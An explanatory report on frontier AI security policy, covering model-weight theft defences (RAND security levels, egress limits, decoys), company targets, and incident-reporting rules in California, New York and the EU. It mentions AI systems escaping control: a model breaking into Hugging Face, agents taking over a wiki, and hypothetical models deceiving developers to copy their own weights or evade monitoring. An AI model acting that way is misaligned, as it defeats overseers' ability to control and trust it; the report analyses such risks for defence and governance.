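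Anthropic's table of capability thresholds lists two ways outsiders could cause harm with a model, by using the company's products or by stealing the weights. Distillation arguably counts as a use of the products, but the table does not list it or what a developer should do about it. A company could therefore meet the table's standards for product safeguards and weight security while a competitor copied much of what its model can do.

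### Whether to keep the strongest models internal

One reason to keep a model inside the company is that outsiders then find it much harder to distil or misuse. By November 2026, people at Anthropic and OpenAI were seriously debating whether to do this with future frontier models. More than two dozen people familiar with the discussions told Mills that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been difficult or impossible to control in some tests.

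The sources disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep the models inside the companies but let outsiders benefit through products for particular fields, such as science or mathematics. Several employees feared that executives would put profit before safety. The sources were anonymous, so it is hard to tell how common each view is among the staff.

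OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility begins during training. It added that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had already delayed the first phase of a recent model's training to improve security. In these replies, neither company ruled out keeping a model internal.

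Anthropic's point is strong, because restricting a model to staff protects against malicious customers but does much less if the model itself is the danger. The model that broke into Hugging Face was an internal research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. An internal model may also work directly on its developer's source code and security systems, where a mistake or deliberate sabotage could affect every later model.

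Internal-only use would also widen the gap between AI companies and everyone else. If companies never release their most capable models, a few companies will decide which problems the models work on and who benefits. Products for particular fields would share some of the benefits, but the companies would still choose the fields.

Outsiders would also find it harder to check what the companies say about their models. In its April review of Anthropic's evidence on automated research, METR relied partly on Claude Opus 4.6's record in public use, which an internal model would not have. Evaluators working inside the companies could provide some of the missing evidence, but NPR found OpenAI's pilot much more restrictive than Sam Altman had promised. Transluce cannot publish what it learns in the pilot about internal-only models.

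A restriction is easier to defend when it is temporary. If a model can find thousands of security flaws, giving it to defenders first lets them fix many of those flaws before attackers have a similar model, and the company can widen access as the fixes are made. The restriction has no such end point if the company is holding the model back because it cannot control it. In that case, it is also hard to justify letting thousands of employees use the model on the company's own systems, and the sources who want to stop training have the more consistent position.

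## How model weights are protected from theft

A company that keeps its strongest model for internal use still has to stop outsiders from copying the weights. A thief would get the result of the entire training run for almost nothing. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, but anyone with the weights could run the model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, points out that a rival country that stole the weights could also erase years of technological lead.

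Weights are easier to protect than most of a developer's other secrets. They can fill terabytes of storage, so copying them takes time and creates traffic that a security team can notice. Few employees need to read them directly. A model's design is harder to protect because an engineer can remember it and share it without copying any files.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed more than 30 experts, including security staff at AI companies and national security officials. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to an armed break-in. They also sorted attackers into five groups by resources and defined a security level (SL) for each group.

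| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, basic access controls, a commercial cloud provider's data centres |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, managed encryption keys, logs of all sensitive actions, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist groups and disgruntled employees | Approval by several people, software that lets staff use weights without copying them, an insider-threat programme, decoys |
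| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of weights even while in use |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, protection equal to that for top-secret material |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The higher levels also require multiple independent layers of defence, so that an attacker who gets through one still faces others. RAND recommended two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

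The step from SL3 to SL4 is especially hard. Eight of the 38 attack methods are probably beyond criminals and insiders but available to states, and the leading states can carry out SL4-type operations more than 100 times a year. At SL4 a company can no longer trust ordinary software or general-purpose hardware at critical points, and it has to sacrifice much more convenience and productivity. Even SL5 requires only a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority state operations, and in 2024 RAND considered that level impossible to achieve.

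Each RAND security level (SL) is only a goal. RAND also published a list of measures for each level, which it calls a benchmark, but warned that the lists are not a complete standard. Two companies can therefore both say they aim for SL3 while taking quite different measures, and outsiders have no agreed test for whether either has succeeded.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more at each higher level. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

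AI is also making attackers stronger. RAND ranked attackers partly by skill and staff, which a good hacking model can now supply. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, said in its testimony *The AI Security Landscape* that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used hacking test. A small criminal group with a model like that might attack as effectively as a much larger one, so a company that never improved its defences would gradually become less secure. This already seems to affect Anthropic's planning. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) interprets hacking as the biggest cause of changes throughout Anthropic's report, including in the appendix on weight security.

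RAND made only minor corrections to its report in June 2024, and the five levels still seem to be current. In July 2026 it published a companion study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which lists 44 ways to steal knowledge of the techniques that make models better and proposes five levels of protection for it. Some of these techniques can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen, so a company could guard its weights perfectly and still lose much of its lead.

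### What each company aims for

| Company and document | Models covered | Security target |
|---|---|---|
| Google, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Could add to severe harm through weapons, hacking or manipulation | "Security Level 2+" |
| Google, version 3.1 | Has substantially sped up AI progress | SL3 |
| Google, version 3.1 | Could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | SL4, which Google says the whole field must adopt |
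| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Could help people with basic training make known kinds of biological or chemical weapons | At least its existing ASL-3 protections |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Could replace the rare experts needed to develop new kinds | Own plan: ASL-3 protections for more uses. For the industry: roughly SL4 |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Could automate or dramatically speed up research | Own plan: security research and central monitoring. For the industry: roughly SL4 |
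| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Models the framework covers | A list of controls, with no RAND level |

Google introduced Security Level 2+ in April 2026. It adds measures to SL2, such as background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team and round-the-clock incident response, to protect against insiders and well-resourced groups without state backing. RAND assigned most of these attackers to SL3. But Google's description of SL2+ doesn't mention stopping one person from gaining access alone or stopping data from leaving. Google mentions these only when it describes its own SL3.

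Google justifies the lower target partly by arguing that stricter security would hinder innovation. It also argues that the groups that would gain most from a model's help with weapons are unlikely to be able to steal it. But a more capable thief could steal the weights and publish them, and those groups could then download the model.

Google's security levels are recommendations, and the company can depart from them. It may decide that weaker security is adequate if, for example, other companies apply the same level of security to similar models. If several companies reasoned this way, each could use the others' weak security to justify its own.

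Anthropic designed its ASL-3 security standard to stop most attackers, but not state programmes that specifically target the company. On 14 May 2025, the month it activated the standard, Anthropic also excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers the standard is meant to stop. Previously, the only insiders it had excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new category covered the employees best placed to steal a model, because a footnote defined it broadly to include anyone who had access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access.

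Anthropic gave two reasons for the change. It said the danger from help with biological weapons depends on many people having an unguarded model, and it thought a trick that defeats the safeguards was more likely to cause this than theft. For automated research, it was more worried about an AI system sabotaging the company from within than about stolen weights. It added that only a small number of employees might be capable of stealing them. However, one employee could give everyone an unguarded model by posting the weights online. The exclusion also means that ASL-3 falls short of RAND's SL3, which covers insiders.

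Anthropic's recommendation that the industry reach roughly SL4 depends on who might attack. Developers would have to defend against the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime, but companies and countries inside the regime would not need to protect their weights from one another. An international agreement could therefore reduce the security that each developer needs. Anthropic says in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it hopes to stay "highly protected against most attackers' attempts", but it does not guarantee any particular level of effectiveness against future attacks (Anthropic, 2026).

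The 2025 policies of the other four companies are less specific than Google's. xAI aims to stop a motivated attacker without state backing. Microsoft promises to protect the models it rates high-risk from most criminal groups and insiders. Amazon promises measures against unauthorised access to weights but does not specify a security level. For its most dangerous category of model, Meta promises to prevent theft only as far as this is technically feasible and commercially practicable.

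The EU's Code of Practice also lets companies choose their own security target, but sets a minimum. Each signatory must specify which attackers its security should stop, including outsiders without state backing, insiders, and any other attackers it expects given what its models can do now and may do later. The minimum doesn't mention states, but a company that expects a state to attack it must include that state. Unlike Anthropic in 2025, the Code makes no exception for insiders with access to the weights. It also calls for a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, which means going beyond best practice, as METR (2025) points out. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, but doesn't set a required level of security.

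### The controls one by one

Anthropic's plan for ASL-3, published in October 2024, is still the most detailed public description of a company's controls. The plan was not binding, though Anthropic said many of the measures were already in place.

#### Encryption

Encryption makes a stolen disk or an intercepted file useless without the key. OpenAI encrypts its weights in storage and in transit. But an attacker who steals the key can still read the weights. So can an attacker who controls the server while the weights are in use, because chips normally have to decrypt them before computing with them.

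Confidential computing decrypts the weights only inside a protected part of the hardware that even the server's administrators cannot read. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported it as the next step, though it was not ready for production in mid-2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes gaps that remained in March 2026. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the computer's main processor for part of the protection, and chipmakers do not promise that their protections will withstand physical attacks.

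Encrypting weights in the data centre also does not protect copies stored elsewhere. *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that weights are sometimes still on researchers' laptops. RAND's measures prohibit this from SL2 upwards.

#### Approval by several people

Requiring several people to approve access prevents any employee from opening the weights alone. In Anthropic's plan, an employee has to explain the request, confirm it with a physical security device and get a colleague's approval. This stops a lone thief or a hacker with one stolen password, but not two employees working together, and it gives little protection if colleagues approve requests without reading them.

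RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought such a drastic reduction unnecessary or impractical. A company can reduce the number of people who need direct access by giving researchers software that runs experiments on the weights and returns only the results.

#### Temporary permissions

Anthropic planned to replace permanent access to model weights with temporary permissions limited to the task at hand. An attacker who broke into a researcher's account while it had no such permission could not reach the weights, but could wait until the researcher next received access and steal them then.

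#### Approved software only

Anthropic also planned to let employees' computers run only software it had approved, which blocks most malicious programs. But approved software can have flaws or come from the supplier with malicious code inside. Attackers can also misuse legitimate tools already on the machine.

The same problem arises on AI chips. An attacker could combine several permitted operations into a sequence that leaks data, and Thiergart and colleagues say current chips cannot prevent this.

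#### Limits on outgoing data

Because model weights are large, a company can slow down a thief by limiting how fast data leaves the systems that hold them. For example, a model with one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, would take up 8 trillion bits.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy the model |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days |
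| 1 megabit per second | 8 million seconds, or about 93 days |

If outbound data were limited to 10 megabits per second, a security team would have more than a week to notice the theft of a model's weights and cut the connection. The limit slows even an undetected intruder, provided that hardware enforces it and the intruder cannot change the setting.

A thief could still cut the transfer time from 9.3 days to about 4.6 by compressing each parameter to half a byte, with some loss of quality. If the company kept copies at ten sites, each with its own limit of 10 megabits per second, a thief who had broken into all ten could take a tenth of the model from each and finish in less than a day.

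The model's answers have to leave through the same connection. If each token takes four bytes and a conversation produces 50 tokens per second, a 10-megabit connection could carry about 6,000 conversations at once. A service with a million simultaneous conversations would need 1.6 gigabits per second, which is enough to copy the model in less than an hour and a half. The company could divide the service among many sites with separate limits, but it would have more copies to guard.

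This tension may explain the "heated debate" over the limits among RAND's experts. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to work within, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The limits seem best suited to models used only for a company's own research, since these have far fewer users. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by removing a model's written reasoning from its answers, or by analysing results before they leave the protected area.

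Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing data when it activated ASL-3. OpenAI limits the rate of access to its model parameters and by default restricts outgoing connections from the sandboxes where its models run. Neither company seems to have published the rates, so outsiders cannot do this calculation for a real system.

#### Insider-threat programmes

Companies screen staff, train them to report suspicious behaviour, and monitor them for unusual activity. Such programmes may deter a disgruntled employee or reveal one who suddenly downloads large files. They are less reliable against someone with a clean record whom a foreign intelligence service later bribes or blackmails, especially if that person already works with the weights. Close monitoring can also make employees feel distrusted, and RAND's experts argued most about measures that would damage productivity, collaboration and company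 culture.

#### Decoy weights

Anthropic planned to put fake model weights on its systems. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open them, so anyone who does is probably an intruder. These decoys help the company detect an attack, but they don't prevent one, and an insider who knows where the real weights are can avoid them.

#### Physical security

Limits on network traffic do not stop someone from leaving the building with a drive, and a one-terabyte drive can be as small as a thumb. Companies therefore need guards, locks and inspections. Anthropic planned regular sweeps for intruders and hidden surveillance equipment. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer.

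Physical security does little against remote hacking or equipment tampered with before delivery. Developers also rent much of their computing power, so they may depend on another company's guards and technicians. RAND warns that strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another, because a thief needs only one route to the weights.

### What audits and tests establish

OpenAI supports its list of controls with a SOC 2 Type II audit, ISO 27001 certification and penetration tests. These provide some independent evidence, but each is too narrow to establish whether a particular attacker could steal the weights.

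In a SOC 2 Type II audit, an outside accountant checks whether a company's controls were suitable for its stated aims and worked consistently over a period, usually several months. If the company says two people must approve access to a system, the auditor can examine a sample of requests to see whether two people approved each one. The company itself describes the system being audited. Even a favorable report does not show that requiring two approvals would stop a spy.

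ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certified company has a working process for identifying risks, choosing controls, and reviewing and improving them. The company decides which parts of its business the certificate covers and how much risk it will accept, so two certified companies can have very different levels of protection.

In a penetration test, the most direct of these tests, hired hackers try to break in. They can find flaws that nobody thought to look for. But they work within a fixed budget, schedule and set of rules, so an intelligence service with years to prepare might succeed even if they fail.

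Under RAND's benchmarks, security tests are more demanding at higher levels. Testing at SL3 includes a well-funded, elite outside team with access to the system's design and code. SL4 adds specialists with experience of intelligence agencies, along with automated and manual attempts to steal the weights. OpenAI does not say whether its tests are this demanding, so readers cannot tell from its certificates which RAND level it has reached.

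### Known leaks and breaches

There seems to be no public case of hackers stealing the weights of a leading closed model from its developer's own systems. But companies have lost control of weights they had shared. In March 2023 Meta's LLaMA model appeared online after the company gave copies to approved researchers. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked, and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. The companies' own defences mattered little in either case because other people already had the files.

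In other incidents, outsiders obtained information or access to a model, but apparently not weights. In 2023 a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an analysis of security at AI companies. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the day its limited release began. The group could apparently use the model but not copy it, so Anthropic could still cut the group off.

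Rivals have also tried distillation. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes illicit cases, including one that involved the company's most capable family of models.

The lack of a known theft is weak evidence that none has happened. RAND found that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them. Many national security experts also told RAND that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew about had never become public.

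### Whether companies can withstand states without government help

*Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates that the leading AI companies are at roughly SL3, which should prevent theft by criminals and insiders but not by states. This outside estimate may overstate their protection against insiders, since Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats its safeguards are meant to stop. The companies are now exploring what they would need to do to move beyond SL3.

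#### The draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put that level of protection in place within six months of deciding they need it. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to its draft standard but do not necessarily endorse all of it. Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion.

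One proposal is to keep weights in "Weight Enclaves", small isolated areas inside a larger network that has no connection to the outside world. Each enclave would occupy a single building and run only approved code. Hardware would limit how much data could leave it, and staff would have to move anything larger on encrypted drives. These restrictions could make it impractical to train one model across several distant data centres, as developers may want to do when no single site has enough power or chips.

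Under the draft, nobody could enter the most sensitive areas alone. The draft divides staff into five tiers, with interviews of candidates and their references for the top two. It calls this the closest a private company can come to government security clearance, but leaves open whether it is sufficient.

In the draft, isolation is mainly meant for a company whose models are close to automating AI research. Such a company would get more value from using its models internally than from selling access, so it would lose less from isolation than a company serving millions of customers would.

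#### Anthropic's "moonshot" projects

In February 2026 Anthropic promised to start one to three experimental security projects by 1 April, and it chose two. One was a small-scale trial of working under extreme security, with isolated networks and equally strict physical protection. The other was a way to prove that a model's output came from a particular set of weights. This would reveal whether an attacker had altered or replaced the model, but it would not stop anyone from copying the weights.

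In May Anthropic moved the deadline for the isolation project's initial study of components and costs from 15 May to 30 September, so that staff could work on more ordinary improvements. It also said that, after early discussions, it was "skeptical" that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, when powerful AI might arrive.

By October, Anthropic was more optimistic. According to its *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of past targets, it had built trial environments and run real workloads in them to measure how much they reduced productivity. It had listed the controls it would need and begun implementing them, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. However, it had given physical security less attention than planned. Anthropic considers the goal "broadly achieved", but it both set the goal and assessed the result.

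As part of the verification project, Anthropic now signs all its internal token traffic so that it can detect tampering. The system has caught one rare but harmless error.

Anthropic's ordinary improvements may matter more in the short term. In May 2026, its roadmap set a goal of completing a "strong majority" of a list of security upgrades by July 2027. The roadmap also says Anthropic's models could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. If both dates hold, Anthropic could have the model most worth stealing several months before it finishes the upgrades.

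#### The case for government help

RAND concluded in 2024 that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach SL5. Governments can investigate people's backgrounds more thoroughly than employers can, and they have secret intelligence on how other states attack. The draft SL5 standard also mentions the US government's Trusted Foundry programme for secure chipmaking, which private companies can use only for government contract work.

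Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, now proposes a national effort, and warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI will also make less well-resourced attackers more dangerous. *After Mythos*, a set of proposals from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests a more limited step, in which the NSA would help developers and the data centres that hold their weights to detect threats. Companies could choose whether to take part.

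Government help would not guarantee that weights stay secure. RAND's examples of serious breaches include US intelligence agencies losing some of their hacking tools. An agency that monitored a developer's networks would also learn about its business, which would give the agency another way to pressure it. RAND adds that a developer will find it much harder to protect its weights if its own country's intelligence services are willing to use their powers against it.

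The evidence favours companies getting help to reach SL5, especially with vetting staff and detecting foreign operations, but it is less clear that they need to wait for help with SL4. RAND's SL4 measures are expensive and inconvenient, but many are within a company's control, including isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data and realistic tests in which people try to steal the weights. Google and Anthropic hesitate to promise SL4 on their own mainly because their rivals might not accept the same expense and inconvenience.

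### When a company publishes the weights

Some developers release their weights for anyone to download. Researchers can then study the model closely, and businesses can adapt it and run it on their own computers without sending data to the developer. Once the weights are public, the developer has no reason to guard its own copies from theft, and it cannot recall the model if someone discovers a dangerous use.

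The important security decision therefore comes before release, when the developer needs to know what the model could do without its safeguards, as OpenAI tried to find out for gpt-oss. Until release, the developer also has to protect the weights as it would a closed model's, because a thief could release them before the developer has decided whether to.

Google's framework allows the company to publish the weights of a model that has reached a Critical Capability Level if it decides that the benefits outweigh the risks. It can do so even at the thresholds where the framework recommends SL3 or SL4. The EU's Code exempts a model from its security requirements if the model is less capable than one whose weights are already public, because a thief would gain little.

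As public models improve, stealing older closed ones becomes less valuable. IAPS estimates that China's AI industry is about seven to eight months behind the leading US companies, and several Chinese developers publish their weights. If that gap holds, guarding a US model's weights may keep its abilities from becoming widely available for less than a year. That delay is still useful if defenders get early access to the model and use the time to repair software or prepare for new biological threats.

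## Incident response plans and reporting deadlines

If someone steals a model's weights or a model escapes from a test, the developer has to notice, limit the damage and decide whom to tell. Section 2.6 of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework summarises the company's internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan. OpenAI has a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents, and that plan may cover some of the events the company must report by law.

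### OpenAI's plan from detection to lessons learned

OpenAI expects to learn of incidents from automated monitoring, employees, users' complaints, regulators, the press, and its own reviews of activity on and off its platform. The EU's Code of Practice asks companies to check other sources too, such as police reports, research papers and databases of AI incidents. Companies also have to tell users and the businesses that build on their models how to report a problem.

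During triage, the next step, staff decide whether the event counts as an AI safety incident, rate its severity and alert the relevant teams. The plan's definitions are broader than the law's, so staff can respond without first settling whether an event is legally reportable. OpenAI does not publish its severity scale, so outsiders cannot tell, for example, whether it would rate the theft of a model as more severe than a model tampering with its own monitoring.

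Response teams then contain the incident and investigate its cause, scope and impact. Section 2.6 sets no time limits for this, but OpenAI adopted one in August 2026 for alerts about its internal models. If safety and research staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is a false alarm, they halt the process that triggered it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The rule makes stopping the default, so nobody has to prove that an alert is real before acting, although a fast AI agent can do a lot of damage in half an hour.

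After the investigation, OpenAI makes longer-term changes to address the cause. It "may also conduct a retrospective if needed" to record what it learned and follow up on unfinished work. The retrospective is the weakest step in the plan, because OpenAI could close even a serious incident without writing down its lessons. OpenAI reviews the whole framework at least once a year, and it may take incidents at other companies into account.

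In the last step of the summary, OpenAI decides whether to tell anyone outside the company. It checks what the law and its voluntary commitments require, and whether it should contact anyone else. In practice, this step has to start before the others are finished, because some legal deadlines are only two or three days long and finding the root cause of a sophisticated break-in can take weeks.

Among the other core companies' policies, Google's recommends round-the-clock incident response. The companies' plans should become easier to compare from January 2027, when New York will require large developers to publish a detailed description of how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents.

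### OpenAI's voluntary disclosure procedure

On 5 September 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. It promised rules for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Eleven days later OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with reports on six other incidents.

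Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe how the procedure works. Any employee can flag a suspected case of misalignment, and the safety and alignment teams review it and assign it to one of three tracks:

| Track | When OpenAI tells the public |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Within six business days |
| Minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving third parties | Later than on the other tracks |

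OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it has finished investigating. It may also delay publishing details for legal or security reasons, or to give others time to fix a flaw. It says it favours transparency even when it is unsure how significant an incident is. This is a useful principle, because early signs of a dangerous tendency may look trivial.

The slow track covers many cases where outsiders most need information. If a model has broken into another company's systems, that company's customers may be at risk while OpenAI investigates. OpenAI could limit the problem by always publishing an initial notice without technical details, but this is optional under the procedure.

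The deadlines also help only after someone has noticed the behaviour. The earliest of the first six incidents happened in October 2025, about 11 months before OpenAI disclosed it. OpenAI describes all six as behaviour it had observed in the previous six months, so it may not have noticed the earliest one until spring 2026.

If managers decide against disclosing a case, an employee who disagrees can take it to senior leadership, who may also want to avoid bad publicity. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lets staff report concerns anonymously and bans retaliation against those who report in good faith, but the disputed dismissals in October may have made employees more hesitant to speak up. Employees can also go outside the company, because California lets members of the public file incident reports through the portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.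 However, these reports are for critical safety incidents, which the law defines narrowly.

### Legal definitions and deadlines

California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act require developers to report critical safety incidents. The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", and the Code of Practice sets deadlines for companies that have signed it.

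Under the New York law, set out in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a theft of model weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The same is true of losing control of a model. California's definition has the same limit, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also qualifies. In New York, this means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage, even if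 a theft caused it.

The remaining category applies even if no one is injured. It covers incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it.

The EU deadlines in the table come from the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, and California's come from the copy of SB 53's reporting section on Counsel Stack, a legal website.

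| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Rules since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Theft of weights | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury | Reportable as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury | Reportable if it leads to a serious breach or harm listed in the code |
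| Other reportable events | Harm from a catastrophic risk; a rogue model that materially increases such a risk | Harm from a catastrophic risk; deception that shows a materially increased risk | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure; death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental-rights law |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
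| Main deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts supporting a reasonable belief, that an incident occurred | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | No separate deadline |
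| Later reports | Developer may amend its report | Developer may amend its report | Updates at least every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution |
| What the public receives | Anonymised annual summary, from 1 January 2027 | Anonymised annual summary, from 1 January 2028 | No public incident report required |

New York finalized its law later than California. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes amendments that the governor signed on 27 March 2026. The amendments brought some definitions closer to California's but set a much shorter reporting deadline than California does.

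The deadlines start at different moments. California's 15 days begin when a developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours can start as soon as the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, which leaves less room to delay reporting by prolonging an investigation. The EU's deadlines start when the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report.

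The American forms require only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. In an initial EU report, the company must also identify the harm and the victims, trace the events that led to the harm, and describe what it has done and what it recommends that the authorities do. The final report adds a root cause analysis. The Commission published a template in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Companies can file an incomplete EU report, provided they record what they do not yet know.

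### A theft discovered on a Monday

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, when all three sets of rules are in effect, a developer discovers that an outsider has copied the weights of one of its most capable models. The developer sells access to the model in California, New York and the EU, and has signed the Code of Practice. Nobody has been hurt so far.

The company has to send an initial report to the EU's AI Office by Saturday 6 March. It does not have to report the theft to California or New York under these laws, because there has been no death or injury. The 24-hour rule applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent danger, but on a literal reading this theft is not yet a critical safety incident. Even if the company expected the thief to use the model in an attack, it could therefore have no duty under either state's incident rules to warn anyone.

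Now suppose that at 9 a.m. on Wednesday 10 March, the company learns that criminals have used the stolen model to attack a European hospital and that a patient has died as a result. The theft now qualifies in both states. The company has until 9 a.m. on Saturday 13 March to report it to New York. California's deadline is probably Thursday 25 March, 15 days after the company learned of the death. A cautious lawyer might count from the discovery of the theft instead, which would make the deadline 16 March.

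The death also creates a new EU deadline of Saturday 20 March. If the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, the company must report the disruption by Friday 12 March. If more patients are in imminent danger, both state laws require the company to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, by 9 a.m. on Thursday 11 March.

The deadlines would be different if the model had copied its own weights out of the company's systems on 1 March. If it had deceived the company to do so, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, both states would require a report even though nobody had been hurt.

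| What the company learns | EU | New York | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March: an outsider copied the weights and nobody is hurt | 6 March | No report required | No report required |
| 1 March: the model copied itself through deception that materially increases catastrophic risk | 6 March | 4 March, 9 a.m. | 16 March |
| 10 March: someone died in an attack using the stolen model | 20 March, or 12 March for critical infrastructure | 13 March, 9 a.m. | Probably 25 March |
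| 10 March: more people are in imminent danger | No extra deadline | 11 March, 9 a.m. | 11 March, 9 a.m. |

If the company were OpenAI, its voluntary procedure could also apply to the model that copied itself. Counting from that Monday, OpenAI would tell the public by Tuesday 9 March if the case was ready for disclosure, or by Wednesday 17 March if it needed a minor investigation. The procedure would not oblige OpenAI to tell the public about a theft by human hackers, because that would not be misalignment.

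In the original case, a company that filed its EU report on 6 March would have to update it by 3 April if the incident was still unresolved. If it resolved the incident on 30 April, its final report would be due by 29 June. Under the Code, an incident counts as resolved when the company has taken steps to reduce the risk and, "if possible", repair the harm, so the company could resolve the incident while the thief still had the weights.

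### What the rules leave out

#### Near misses

The EU's Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Companies do not have to report a near miss by itself, but their report on a serious incident must include any patterns connected with it, such as data on near misses. The American laws cover some near misses through the deception category, but only if the model's behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

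A model could therefore repeatedly try to get around a company's controls, and the company could fix the problem each time without ever having to report it. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out a similar gap for misalignment that causes no security breach or measurable harm. OpenAI's voluntary procedure can cover such cases, but it applies only to OpenAI.

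Requiring developers to report every near miss would flood small agencies with trivial cases, because automated monitors raise many false alarms. A narrower rule could require reports when a model tries to escape its controls, copy its weights or hide its actions, whether or not it succeeds. These attempts are rarer than ordinary errors and can reveal more about what might happen with a stronger model.

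#### Events during training

New York's rules apply to a "frontier model", defined as one that a developer *has trained* with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Read literally, this definition could exclude a model that causes an incident during training, before it reaches that total. The law does cover internal models above the threshold, so a developer cannot avoid reporting simply by never releasing a model.

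Under the EU's Code, companies should manage risks throughout a model's life, including before it goes on the market. But the Code's methods for tracking incidents rely partly on monitoring after release, so it is less clear how the deadlines apply to a model used only inside the company. OpenAI's voluntary procedure is clearer on this point, since the first six reports included behaviour during training.

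#### Harm to third parties

An organisation that an AI model has hacked needs to know quickly so that it can change passwords, repair its systems and warn its customers. These incident rules require developers to tell government agencies, but not the victim. Other laws, such as those on personal data, may still require developers to tell the victim, and New York's act leaves such duties in place.

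The two state laws also exclude many attacks that do serious but limited damage. If a model deleted a small company's records during a test, the loss would be far less than $1 billion and probably nobody would be injured. The EU's Code is better suited to such cases because it covers serious cyberattacks and serious harm to property, without requiring a death or a billion-dollar loss.

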